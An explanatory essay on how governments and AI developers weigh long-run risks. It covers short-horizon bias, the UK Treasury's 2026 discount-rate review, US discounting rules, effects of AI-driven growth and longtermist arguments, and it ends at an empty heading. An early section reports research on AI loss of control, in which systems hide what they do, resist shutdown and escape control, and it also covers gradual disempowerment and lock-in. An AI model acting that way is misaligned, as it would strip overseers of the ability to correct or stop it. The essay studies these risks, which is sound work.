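# How AI developers and governments plan for risks to future generations

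## What makes a risk long-run, and when is a short planning horizon a bias?

Governments and companies often make decisions whose effects outlast the people who make them. Nuclear reactors leave waste for later generations, government borrowing leaves later taxpayers with interest to pay, and burning coal for power changes the climate for centuries. Some researchers now think decisions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) belong in the same category. In the worst outcomes they describe, AI kills everyone, escapes human control, or lets a few people permanently decide how everyone else lives.

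Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, must decide how far ahead to plan, as must the governments that might regulate them. A planning horizon is the span of future time that a plan, budget or rule takes into account. A town can reasonably budget for one year at a time even though its reservoir should last a century. People object to a short horizon when the planner lets a serious later harm grow. Whether the short horizon is then a bias depends on the kind of harm and on why the planner looked no further ahead.

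### Distance and duration

A long-run risk is one whose harm would start late, last a long time, or both. Its distance is the time between a decision and the start of the harm. Its duration is how long the harm lasts, which depends heavily on whether later people can undo it. Distance and duration often go together, which may be why people seldom separate them. In *Governing long problems*, an interview with Maertens (2024), the political scientist Thomas Hale defined "long problems" as those whose cause and effect span more than one human generation. His examples are climate change, pension systems, infrastructure and demographic shifts, which all develop slowly and last a long time.

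Nuclear waste is an extreme long-run risk because its harm can be both long delayed and long-lasting. Spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and a sound store may not leak for generations, so most of the people a leak would hurt do not exist yet. Public debt is a milder case because its burden starts with the first interest payment and builds gradually, and later governments can adjust it by taxing more, spending less or letting the economy grow faster than the debt. However, the costs can arrive sooner if lenders lose confidence.

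Climate change is already doing harm and is gradually getting worse. Hale points out that much of the carbon dioxide from the first industrial coal fires is still in the atmosphere, and according to the publisher's summary of his book *Long Problems* (2024), the effects of warming will last thousands of years. Some of these effects are irreversible. Later societies can cut emissions and adapt, but they cannot bring back a lost species or, on any human timescale, a lost ice sheet.

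An AI catastrophe, if it happens at all, could happen within the working lives of the people now making decisions, and it could be permanent. An official with a four-year planning horizon might well see it begin, but she would leave most of the loss out of her calculations.

Hale names three obstacles to governing long problems, and not all of them apply to AI. "Shadow interests" are those of people not yet alive, who cannot press their case, but a near-term catastrophe would also harm living voters, who can. "Institutional lag" is the gap between a changing problem and rules written for an earlier version of it. United Nations climate bodies still use a 1992 list of industrialised countries; with AI, a comparable gap could open in a year or two. The "early action paradox" applies fully to AI. Officials have to act before anyone has felt the harm, when high uncertainty and low public attention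 favour opponents of action.

### AI outcomes that would reach later generations

Multi-generational stakes are gains or losses that reach people born after the decision-makers are gone. Most of the AI outcomes said to have such stakes are forms of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Extinction is the clearest case because no later generations would exist. The other outcomes may leave people alive but unable to change their situation.

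One of these is loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Their *International AI Safety Report 2026* surveys the evidence, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies. For loss of control to happen, the systems would need to be able to plan over long periods, hide what they do and resist shutdown. They would also need a tendency to use those capabilities against people's intentions, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or an energy grid. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities but fell short of the level required.

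They distinguish this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer steer. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how something like the passive kind could happen and why it might never end. They observe that economies, states and cultures now serve people tolerably well, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, treasuries need taxpayers, and armies need soldiers, who may refuse an order. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has held at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may protect people more than deliberate steering does, and that it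 is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

AI that did most work better and more cheaply would remove a government's dependence on its citizens. The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenue instead of taxes on its citizens and so has less reason to listen to them. A government that taxed AI profits and staffed its police and courts with AI would be in much the same position, and might also be able to predict unrest and stop it early. This could happen even if no AI system plotted it and each one did exactly what its operator asked. Reliance on AI can grow because firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that do not, states fear falling behind their rivals, and individuals find an AI companion more patient than a friend.

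Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice the problem, using one institution to repair another shifts the burden from one to the other. For example, if the state redistributes AI profits so that every citizen keeps an income, citizens can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The result might be relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable and even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, or absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot secure land, energy or other basic needs in competition with AIs. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, and they expect it to be permanent. Regimes and ideologies that failed to meet people's basic needs used to collapse eventually because they needed people to run them, and that limit would be gone. The same group restated the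 argument in *Position* (2025), in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario is unlikely to unfold as written. He objects that every feedback loop in it worsens the decline, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his reading of the history of technology, people interpret an invention, organise around it, and change its course. This is a stronger reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth than to doubt the mechanism behind it. Kulveit and colleagues do explain why resistance might fail, but theory alone will not settle how hard people would push back while they still had leverage. Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives.

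Lock-in, a state of affairs that later generations could not reverse, may come from people who succeed in controlling AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on what could follow if AI made technological progress enormously faster, describes several ways this could happen. Constitutions and scriptures already help institutions last for centuries, partly because people can copy a text unchanged. Advanced AI might let a ruling group make commitments that bind indefinitely, or shape the next generation's preferences so that hardly anyone wanted to undo those commitments. A world government without rival states could also keep its constitution for an extremely long time. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers a related tail risk, an unlikely extreme in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

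The weakest part of the argument is how long lock-in could last. The blog Cold Takes argued that AI might produce societies stable for billions of years, but its later post *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* concedes that this treatment was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Even a regime that nobody could remove for a century would bind several generations, so this weakness matters less for planning than it may seem.

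Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. According to Bengio and colleagues, some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect dangerous behaviour in time. So a government or company that does little about AI catastrophe may simply think one is unlikely.

### Bias and its rivals

Political scientists call the general pattern political short-termism, which Ogami (2024), in *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism*, describes as putting short-term net benefits ahead of long-term ones. That describes an outcome and leaves the cause open. Short-horizon bias is narrower, and it requires three things at once:

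1. The planner accepts that the later harm is serious.
2. The planner could reduce the harm at a cost that its own reckoning justifies.
3. The planner holds back because the cost falls inside its term and the benefit outside.

"Term" here can mean an electoral term, a chief executive's tenure or the time until a company next has to raise money.

A town has an old dam that would cost $10 million to repair this year. Its engineers estimate that, without the repair, there is a 40% chance the dam will collapse in twenty years' time and cause $100 million in damage, an expected loss of $40 million. The town discounts later losses by 3% a year, so it values that loss at about $22 million today, more than twice the price of the repair. The mayor believes the engineers' report, but she shows short-horizon bias by putting off the repair because it would mean a tax rise now, she faces an election in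 two years, and the collapse would happen under a later mayor.

Change one fact at a time and the dam still goes unrepaired, for a different reason.

Suppose nobody has inspected the dam for decades and the mayor doesn't know it is weak. The mayor's failure to act is then due to ignorance, which an inspection would correct. But if the town cancelled its inspections because it feared the bill, the bias caused the ignorance.

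Or suppose the engineers cannot agree on how the dam would fail, and their estimates of the chance run from 1% to 60%. At the town's 3% discount rate, the repair pays only if the chance is above roughly 18%, so the mayor cannot tell whether it would pay. This is deep uncertainty, in which the planner has no probabilities it can trust.

Deliberate discounting is a different case. If the town has openly decided to discount later losses by 8% a year, the expected loss falls to about $8.6 million in today's terms, and the repair is no longer worth its cost. Critics may think 8% is indefensible, but they would be disagreeing with the town's values, which the mayor has applied faithfully.

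Competition can also deter the mayor from repairing the dam. The tax rise to fund the repair would drive the town's main employer to a neighbouring town, which has a weak dam and no plan to mend it. Once the mayor counts the lost jobs, the repair costs more than it saves if only her town acts. If competition is what stops her, she will welcome a rule that requires both towns to repair their dams, so rejecting that rule would show that competition was not the reason.

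Finally, she may be keeping options open until she knows more. Say the dam is safe for ten years, and a two-year survey will show which of two repairs it needs. Waiting is then low-risk and may save the town from paying for the wrong repair. But if the crack could spread beyond repair in the meantime, delay closes options, and the same reasoning favors acting sooner. Bengio and colleagues call the AI policy version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. When the harm would be permanent, waiting may not be the cautious choice.

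Researchers on democracy also have trouble separating these causes. Voters often resist policies that cost money now and pay off much later. Some scholars in Ogami's review attribute this to a natural preference for the immediate, others to doubt that the policy will work or that the government will keep its word. A voter who merely distrusts her local government would pay for a repair if she believed it would be carried out. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the long term*, names three hurdles for costly long-term policies: electoral risk, the difficulty of predicting their effects, and institutional capacity. Only electoral risk resembles short-horizon bias. Difficulty in predicting effects is a form of uncertainty, and a government without the capacity to act fails the test of whether it could have reduced the harm. Democracies also differ substantially in how willing they are to invest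 in long-term goods (Jacobs 2016, *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*), so facing elections is not enough to establish that a government is biased.

### What an observer can check

Outsiders cannot easily see a planner's motives, but they can compare what it publicly says it believes with what it spends. If a mayor calls a dam the gravest danger in her district but gives it only a small share of the budget, she cannot claim she was unaware of the danger, though she could still cite competition or uncertainty.

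We learn more from a promise once keeping it becomes expensive. A mayor who pledges to repair a dam "when funds allow" pays nothing until the money arrives. If she drops the pledge that year, and the engineers have learned nothing new about the dam, the cost is the most likely reason. If a survey has meanwhile shown that the dam is sound, she had a good reason to change her mind.

The end dates of plans are easy to collect, but they don't show on their own whether a short horizon is a bias. A mayor who expected a dam to burst next spring would be right to write a short maintenance plan. A plan that stops at the next election suggests judgement if its end date follows engineers' estimates of when the dam might fail, and bias if it follows the electoral calendar whatever the engineers report.

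The mayor's incentive to repair the dam also depends on who is held responsible for the harm. If the law held her liable for a collapse after she left office, or if the town's insurer raised its premium every year the crack went unrepaired, part of the benefit of repairing it would come during her term. Mayors are most tempted to leave the dam alone when nobody is held responsible, though some will repair it anyway.

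## How do governments price harm to people not yet born?

The choice of discount rate can determine whether a town's dam is worth repairing, and whether a national government builds a railway or regulates a pollutant. It makes a modest difference to a project that pays off within ten years, but over a century it can change the value placed on the same harm almost three-hundredfold.

### From a future loss to a present value

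Present value is what a future gain or loss counts as worth today. Suppose £100 grows by 3% a year after inflation. It becomes £103 after one year, £106.09 after two, and £100 × 1.03^t after t years. Running the sum backwards turns a future amount into a present one:

present value = future amount / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which a government reduces the weight of future gains and losses.

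At a discount rate of 3%, a loss of £1 billion in today's prices that falls on people alive in 100 years counts as £52 million, because it is divided by 1.03^100, or about 19.2. A measure certain to prevent the loss would be worth buying for anything less than that. At 2% the divisor is 7.24 and the loss counts as £138 million, while at 7% the divisor is 868 and the loss counts as £1.2 million. Raising the rate from 2% to 7% multiplies it by 3.5 but divides the value by about 120, because the discount compounds every year.

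A 3% discount rate applies to pounds, and a pound may be worth less in the future for reasons unrelated to who owns it. So a government can use that rate without thinking that a person in the next century matters a twentieth as much as a person now.

### What goes into the rate

Economists separate those reasons with the Ramsey rule, which takes its name from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

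r = δ + μg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, which gives later welfare less weight only because it is later. The yearly growth of consumption per person is g, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. In the usual version of the rule, an extra pound to someone who consumes an amount c is worth 1/c^μ. If μ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of her next pound. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report by two economists for the UK Treasury, recommends a μ of 1.25, which makes a pound worth 2.4 times as much to someone who consumes half as much as another person.

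The rule comes from working out how much extra consumption next year would make up for giving up one pound of consumption now. If consumption grows by g, a pound next year is worth 1/(1 + g)^μ of a pound now, because people will be richer. Pure time preference reduces that value further, by a factor of 1/(1 + δ). Society therefore needs (1 + δ)(1 + g)^μ pounds next year to make up for the lost pound. When the rates are small, this is about 1 + δ + μg, so the discount rate is about δ + μg.

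With δ at 0.5%, μ at 1.25 and g at 1.5%, the rule gives a discount rate of 2.375%, and the billion-pound loss counts as about £95 million. Pure time preference alone would reduce it to £607 million, and growth alone would reduce it to £156 million. Most of the discount therefore comes from a forecast that people in a century will be more than four times as rich as we are. Philosophers dispute whether δ should be above zero, but setting it to zero would leave most of the discount in place.

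The UK adds a third term, L, so that r = δ + μg + L. For years the Treasury set δ at 0.5%, μ at 1, g at 2% and L at 1%, which gave a discount rate of 3.5%. It described L as an allowance for catastrophic risk. A flood barrier is no use in 2100 if a disaster has already destroyed the city behind it, and a 1% yearly chance of such a disaster gives the city a 37% chance of lasting a century. However, Freeman and Groom found that L combined the risks of human extinction, an individual's death and a project becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions.

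### The 2026 review of the UK rate

These numbers matter in Britain because departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the official guidance on appraisal, when they propose significant public spending. The Treasury commissioned the review after complaints that the Green Book was bad at assessing "transformational" change, meaning investments that alter a whole region or economy. Freeman and Groom started work in December 2025 and reported at the end of June 2026. They surveyed interested parties, held panels with academic experts, compared other countries' guidance, and re-estimated the models using British consumption data going back to 1830.

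They regard the Ramsey rule as a simplification that gives a first estimate, to be checked against other evidence. Their recommended values differ from the old ones in most places:

| Term | Old value | Recommended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Falling value of an extra pound (μ) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
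| Ramsey estimate without L | 2.5% | 1.875% |
| Rate without L, after other evidence | 2.5% | 2% |
| L | 1% | 1% |
| Headline rate | 3.5% | 3% |

The old growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999, and growth has since been slower. The new rare-disaster term accounts for the small chance of a severe slump or something worse, which would leave people much poorer and badly in need of whatever people before them had saved. That possibility is a reason to save more now, so it lowers the discount rate.

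The risk of disaster raised the discount rate under the old reading of L, but lowers it under the new term. Both can be right because they concern different kinds of disaster. A chance of extinction reduces what a flood barrier is worth today, because the barrier has no value if nobody survives to use it. If people survive but are destitute, anything that still helps them is worth more than it would have been in good times. An AI catastrophe could be of either kind, so it is hard to say in general whether the danger should raise or lower the rate.

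Freeman and Groom compared the 1.875% with yields on inflation-protected UK government bonds. In June 2026 these were 1.7% on ten-year bonds and 2.2% on twenty- and thirty-year bonds. They rounded up to 2% because of these yields, the survey and foreign guidance.

Freeman and Groom kept L at 1% but changed its meaning to a premium for systematic risk, the risk that a project's benefits rise and fall with the whole economy. A new railway carries most passengers in a boom, when an extra pound matters least, so its uncertain benefits should be valued somewhat less than guaranteed ones. According to an older theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind, governments could ignore such risk because they spread it across so many taxpayers. Freeman and Groom think the evidence no longer supports that. Models of social welfare implied a premium of about 0.5%, while financial markets implied 1.9% for an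 average public project. Their 1% is a judgement between the two, close to what the survey respondents suggested.

Some projects do the most good when everything else is going badly. A vaccine stockpile, for example, goes unused in most years but is extremely valuable in a pandemic. Freeman and Groom call this kind of spending social insurance and recommend replacing its 1% premium with −0.5%, which would make the discount rate 1.5%. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. To use the lower rate, a department would have to persuade the Treasury that its project has significant social insurance properties.

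### Why the rate falls with distance

Since 2003 the Green Book has applied lower discount rates to more distant years. The main reason is that nobody knows how fast the economy will grow over a century, and averaging over possible futures gives a different answer from using the average growth rate.

If long-run growth is equally likely to be zero or 3% a year, it averages 1.5%, as in the earlier example. With δ at 0.5% and μ at 1.25, the discount rate is 0.5% if growth is zero and 4.25% if growth is 3%. The billion-pound loss is then worth £607 million today in the first case and £16 million in the second. Its expected value today is the average of the two, £311 million, which is over three times the £95 million we got by assuming growth of 1.5% for certain.

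A constant rate of about 1.2% would turn £1 billion into £311 million. The equivalent rate is 2.2% for a loss in ten years and 1.9% for a loss in thirty. The rate falls because the prosperous future contributes less and less to the average, until almost all the present value comes from the possibility of stagnation. Money that might reach poor descendants keeps its value, even though they may turn out to be rich.

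The argument works only if slow growth persists. If slow and fast years soon evened out, growth over a century would be much the same in every scenario. When Freeman and Groom fitted the standard model to British data since 1830, consumption was too steady to justify a large decline in the discount rate. They found a large decline only when they allowed for uncertainty about which growth regime the country will be in. Their survey supports this approach, since many respondents expected growth to drift down from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. On that basis, the rate falls by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years, compared with a full point under the old schedule, and hardly at all afterwards.

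A declining discount rate schedule applies one rate to the first 30 years, a lower rate to the next 45, and a still lower rate to the 25 after that. To calculate the present value of a loss in year 100, analysts compound each rate over its own period, multiply the three results together, and divide the loss by the product.

| Rates applied | Divisor over 100 years | £1 billion counts as |
|---|---|---|
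| 7% throughout | 1.07^100 = 868 | £1.2 million |
| 3% throughout | 1.03^100 = 19.2 | £52 million |
| 2% throughout | 1.02^100 = 7.24 | £138 million |
| Old UK schedule: 3.5%, 3%, 2.5% | 1.035^30 × 1.03^45 × 1.025^25 = 19.7 | £51 million |
| Recommended for standard projects: 3%, 2.5%, 2.25% | 1.03^30 × 1.025^45 × 1.0225^25 = 12.9 | £78 million |
| Recommended for social insurance: 1.5%, 1%, 0.75% | 1.015^30 × 1.01^45 × 1.0075^25 = 2.95 | £339 million |

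The old schedule gave the distant future more weight than its headline rate implied, since a constant 3.5% would have valued the loss at only £32 million. The difference between the last two rows is larger than the effect of any change to the standard rate. Preventing a given loss is worth more than four times as much if the Treasury accepts that the measure is social insurance.

The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the headline rate from 3.5% to 3% in the October 2026 Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. They also promised to review the rate every five years. The headline cut leaves open which rates will apply after year 30 and whether social insurance will get its own rate. If the old bands of 3% and 2.5% stayed for later years, the cut would raise the value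 of our billion-pound loss from £51 million to £59 million. The rest of the increase to £78 million depends on the lower bands that Freeman and Groom proposed.

### The American reversal

The United States has changed its discount rates more abruptly. In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that reviews federal regulations, instructed regulators in Circular A-4 to use both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate reflected how people trade consumption now against consumption later. The 7% rate estimated what private investment earned before tax. A regulation that cost £10 million and prevented our billion-pound loss would easily pass a cost-benefit test at 3% and fail badly at 7%. The circular also let agencies add a test at a lower rate for effects on later generations.

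In 2023 the Biden administration replaced both figures with a single rate of 2%, which would fall further over the long run. In 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the new circular and restored the old one. Within two years, the official value of a loss a century away rose from £1.2–52 million to at least £138 million, then fell back to the earlier range.

Critics of the 2% rate argued that regulation has an opportunity cost. A firm that spends money on cleaner chimneys cannot spend it on new machines, and if the machines would have earned 7%, later generations lose that return. Under the 2023 circular, agencies were to account for this by putting a higher price on the private investment a rule displaces, and to use the discount rate only for time. This seems a better way to make the correction, because only part of the cost of a rule comes out of investment. The opportunity-cost argument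 is also weakest over a century. At 7%, £1.2 million would grow to £1 billion in 100 years. But that would compensate the people harmed only if somebody reinvested all the returns for four generations and then gave them the money, and no government has set up a fund to do this.

A second, stronger objection is that bond yields reflect what savers accept for a safe return, while the benefits of regulation are risky. Freeman and Groom account for this by adding a premium for systematic risk, which raises their rate from a riskless 2% to a standard 3%. Even if they had used their market-based premium of 1.9%, the rate for an average British project would have been about 4%, well below 7%.

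Bond yields also fluctuate, so a rate tied to them may reflect the conditions of a particular decade. Freeman and Groom attribute much of the recent gap between yields and the Treasury's rate to special causes, including quantitative easing, the central bank's large-scale purchases of government bonds. They advise an early review if inflation-adjusted yields stay negative for a sustained period. Regular reviews let officials update the rate as the evidence changes, but they also give each new government a chance to choose a rate that suits its plans. Freeman and Groom observe that official bodies often reach different answers even after studying the question carefully. An official who rejects a long-term measure at a 7% rate may therefore be applying a defensible rule, or may have inherited one that somebody chose because it rejects such measures.

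### What fast growth from AI would do to the sum

Some forecasters think advanced AI could make economies grow many times faster. If consumption per person grew by 10% a year, with δ at 0.5% and μ at 1.25, the Ramsey rule would give a discount rate of 13% (0.5% + 1.25 × 10%). Discounting at that rate for a century means dividing by about 203,000, so the billion-pound loss would count as £4,900. Even if the boom lasted only twenty years and growth then returned to 1.5%, the loss would count as £13 million, compared with £95 million without the boom.

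The £4,900 figure is arithmetically correct, but it is the price of avoiding a fixed £1 billion loss, which has little to do with catastrophe. After a century of 10% growth, people would be nearly 14,000 times richer than today, and £1 billion would be as small a share of their economy as about £73,000 is of ours. We would not give up much now to spare them that loss. The AI catastrophes described earlier would instead destroy some large share of everything people had, or all of it, and the value of that share rises as the economy grows.

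Suppose instead that the loss would be £1 billion in today's economy and grows in step with consumption. With consumption growing by 10% a year and a discount rate of 13%, the present value of the loss falls by only about 3% for each year it is delayed. A loss 100 years away counts as £68 million, compared with about £424 million under ordinary growth of 1.5%. Fast growth therefore reduces the present value of a proportional loss by a factor of about six, whereas it reduced the fixed sum's by a factor of nearly 20,000. If μ were exactly 1, growth would make no difference to the present value of a proportional loss.

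The same reasoning applies to deaths, since richer people will pay more to avoid dying. The old Green Book accounted for this with a separate 1.5% rate for health effects, which left out the growth term. Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate rate and have analysts raise the money value of health each year, perhaps by about 2%, before applying the ordinary rate. Either method, applied consistently, stops economic growth from reducing the value placed on future lives. An analyst who applied a 13% rate to future lives valued at today's prices would undervalue them by an enormous factor.

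Another difficulty is that g is an average. If AI produced a boom whose gains went mostly to the AI's owners, average consumption might grow by 10% a year while most people's did not grow at all. For people whose consumption does not grow, the growth term is zero and the rate is just δ, so a £1 billion loss shared among them counts as £607 million. Freeman and Groom advise the Treasury to consider carefully whether average or median consumption is the right reference point when it weights gains to richer and poorer people. In Britain today the two grow at broadly comparable rates over long periods. In scenarios where human labour loses its value, the choice between them could matter more than everything else in the calculation.

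Nobody knows whether the boom will happen. If 10% growth and zero growth are equally likely, the billion-pound loss counts as £4,900 in the first case and £607 million in the second, an average of about £304 million. A 50% chance of an extraordinary boom therefore roughly halves the weight of a fixed future loss, compared with zero growth. Over a century, the argument that our descendants will be too rich to need our help has little force unless we are nearly certain of the boom.

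Spending on protection against AI catastrophe might also qualify for the social insurance rate, the lower rate for projects that pay off when consumption is low. A programme to detect engineered viruses, for example, would pay off during an economic collapse if someone used AI to design such a virus, and it closely resembles the pandemic measures that Freeman and Groom describe. Safeguards against AI attacks on power grids look similar. The lower rate is harder to apply to protection against gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over governments and companies while measured output keeps rising. A treasury that looked only at consumption would not count this as a disaster, even if society were losing control of its future.

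### Where the method breaks down

Discounting was designed to value small changes that leave the economy's overall path the same. A new bypass will not alter the growth rate, so an analyst can take g from a forecast, but AI policy could decide whether growth is zero, 1.5% or 10%. An analyst comparing a world with a 13% discount rate to a world with a 2% rate cannot use either rate to value the difference between them. Freeman and Groom make the same point about transformational projects in general, which "may even affect the growth rate of the economy itself". They advise the Treasury to assess these projects with an explicit welfare analysis instead of a standard rate. In practice this means describing how well off people would be under each option in each plausible future, and comparing the totals.

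Extinction causes a different problem for the formula. The value of an extra pound, 1/c^μ, rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, so a calculation that included extinction as very low consumption could justify any expense. Putting extinction into the discount rate instead, as the old L did, gives equally odd results. Suppose there is a 1% chance of extinction every year and a policy designed to reduce that risk would halve it. The chance that humanity survives the century would rise from 37% to 61%. But an analyst who kept L fixed at 1% would discount the policy's later benefits at the original level of risk and never count the improvement in survival.

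Discounting is unreliable over very long periods, even without a catastrophe. No economist can measure the correct discount rate to within a quarter of a percentage point. An error of that size changes the present value of a loss by a little over a quarter over 100 years, and more than threefold over 500. A loss of £1 billion in 500 years counts as £50,000 today at a rate of 2%, but £15,000 at 2.25%. Freeman and Groom therefore end their schedule of discount rates at 125 years and recommend explicit welfare analysis for longer periods, with nuclear decommissioning as their main example.

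Freeman and Groom would also change how officials present effects on later generations. The earlier rules, in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, called for extra analysis when a decision had effects beyond 50 years and involved large and practically irreversible transfers of wealth between generations. For very long-term projects, officials also repeated the calculation with pure time preference set to zero. Freeman and Groom would drop this second calculation and have officials publish the undiscounted gains and losses year by year, so that ministers can see who bears them and argue about fairness openly. Such a table would make a large loss in 2120 harder to overlook, but it would not show how much to spend on preventing that loss, and busy ministers may well prefer a single figure.

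For irreversible outcomes, Freeman and Groom recommend real options, a method that puts a value on being able to decide later. They have environmental losses in mind, but the same arithmetic applies to other permanent harms. Suppose a government can approve a new technology that will bring benefits worth £100 million but has a 30% chance of also doing permanent damage worth £300 million. The expected gain from approving it now is £100 million minus £90 million, or £10 million, so an ordinary appraisal would favour approval. Suppose also that ten years of testing would show for certain whether the technology is harmful. If the government waits, it has a 70% chance of finding the technology safe and collecting the £100 million, and a 30% chance of finding it harmful and rejecting it at no loss. That is worth £70 million in ten years' time, or about £52 million today at a 3% annual discount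 rate, which is about five times the expected gain from approving the technology now.

The advantage disappears if the government learns nothing by waiting, or if a rival country releases the technology in the meantime and the damage crosses borders. Both could plausibly happen with AI. The method makes these assumptions explicit, but officials must still estimate how much they will learn and how others will behave.

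Each of these alternatives gives analysts more freedom than a fixed rate does. The Treasury sets one rate for all departments partly to stop them from choosing rates that favour their own projects, and an explicit welfare analysis restores much of that discretion. For AI, the most contestable input is likely to be the probability of catastrophe. A £1 billion loss that might start in ten years is valued at £744 million with a 3% discount rate and £508 million with a 7% rate, so even the widest official disagreement about rates changes its value by less than half. Lowering the probability from 10% to 0.1% divides the value by a hundred.

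## Does the case for preventing AI catastrophe depend on future generations?

The UK Treasury sets pure time preference at 0.5% a year. Many philosophers think it should be zero. Some argue that future people matter so much in total that protecting them should come before almost everything else. Others think governments should spend far more on preventing AI catastrophe even if they consider only people alive today. Both arguments support many of the same safety programmes, but they differ on how much to spend, what to buy and how fast to develop AI.

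### Why later people might count equally

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick argued that, from an impartial point of view, when someone lives cannot change how much her happiness matters. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined someone leaving broken glass in a wood, where a child treads on it a century later. The cut hurts her as much as it would hurt a child tomorrow, and the fact that she was not yet born makes the carelessness no easier to excuse.

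Even at a low discount rate of 0.5% a year, one death today counts as much as about 147 deaths a thousand years from now. An official would struggle to justify giving an injury 0.5% less weight for every mile between the victim and her office, and Parfit saw no better reason to discount for distance in time.

The most promising defence of pure time preference appeals to special duties. Most people think a parent may favour her own child over a stranger. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that a generation may likewise give each later generation somewhat less weight than the one before, because kinship weakens with distance. If a generation lasts 30 years, the Treasury's 0.5% a year gives each generation about 14% less weight than the one before. With a steady population, all later generations together then count for no more than about six generations like ours, however long humanity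 lasts, which still requires the living to give them a lot of weight. Giving every future person a tenth of the weight of a living one would put no such limit on the total, so a big enough future would still outweigh the present.

### From equal weight to priority

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The case for it assumes that future people matter as much as people today, that there could be a very large number of them, and that we can predictably affect them. The last assumption is needed because a person born in 2200 may be much harder to help than a person alive today. Counting extinction as a loss to the future also requires assuming that it is bad if those future people never live.

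In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the more demanding view that effects on the far future, roughly everything more than a century away, are the most important feature of what we do today. They compare the best ways a society could spend money to benefit the near future and the far future. Their near-future benchmark is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the far future, they estimate how many people are still to come. Their main estimate of 10^24 allows for the chance that humanity settles space or creates conscious digital minds. Their "restricted" estimate of 10^14 assumes that people stay on Earth, with ten billion lives a century for a million years.

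Numbers like these matter only if some effects of today's choices last, and most effects fade. Greaves and MacAskill argue that some conditions persist once the world enters them, such as extinction and possibly rule by an artificial superintelligence with fixed goals. Changing the odds of entering such a condition therefore has effects that last as long as the condition does.

Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The $1 billion therefore lowers the risk by one chance in 100,000. On the restricted estimate, each $100 then does as much good as saving 100 lives, which is 4,000 times better than bednets. On the same estimate, $100 saves 0.02 lives if spent on pandemics and 0.00003 if spent on further asteroid detection, both less than bednets. Anyone who is unwilling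 to count on space settlement or digital minds therefore has to rely on the AI figure, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports it.

### Small chances and short futures

Spending $1 billion for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe may seem fanatical when the same money would save 250,000 lives through bednets. Greaves and MacAskill regard this objection as one of the most pressing, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper. They answer that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences, and that the chances may not be small enough for the problem to arise.

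The second answer works better for AI safety than for galaxies. People wear seat belts to guard against much smaller risks on each journey, and a programme costing more than $1 billion should shift the odds further. The estimate of 10^24 people is different because its size comes from scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill themselves call very uncertain. A planner who doesn't want to base her budget on such scenarios can use the restricted estimate and keep the rest of the argument.

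The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged even the restricted estimate. He argues that people who think humanity is in great danger should expect it to have a short future. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 20% in this century and every later one. If we get through this century, we can expect only four more (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + ... = 4). At ten billion lives a century, that is 40 billion future lives instead of 10^14, and $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.04 of them, not much better than bednets. In the simplest version of Thorstad's model, removing a given fraction of this century's risk is worth that fraction of one century's value, whether the risk is high or low, because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but also shortens the future we can expect.

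Longtermists usually reply that we live in a "time of perils", and that the danger will fall once people have the wealth and technology to control it. If the risk dropped to 0.1% a century after this one, humanity could expect about a thousand further centuries, and $100 would save about ten lives. But if the dangerous period lasted another twenty centuries first, $100 would save only about 0.15 lives. For this reply to work, then, the risk has to fall steeply and soon. A safe superintelligence might reduce it that quickly, though nobody can yet show that it would.

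### Whom would a catastrophe wrong?

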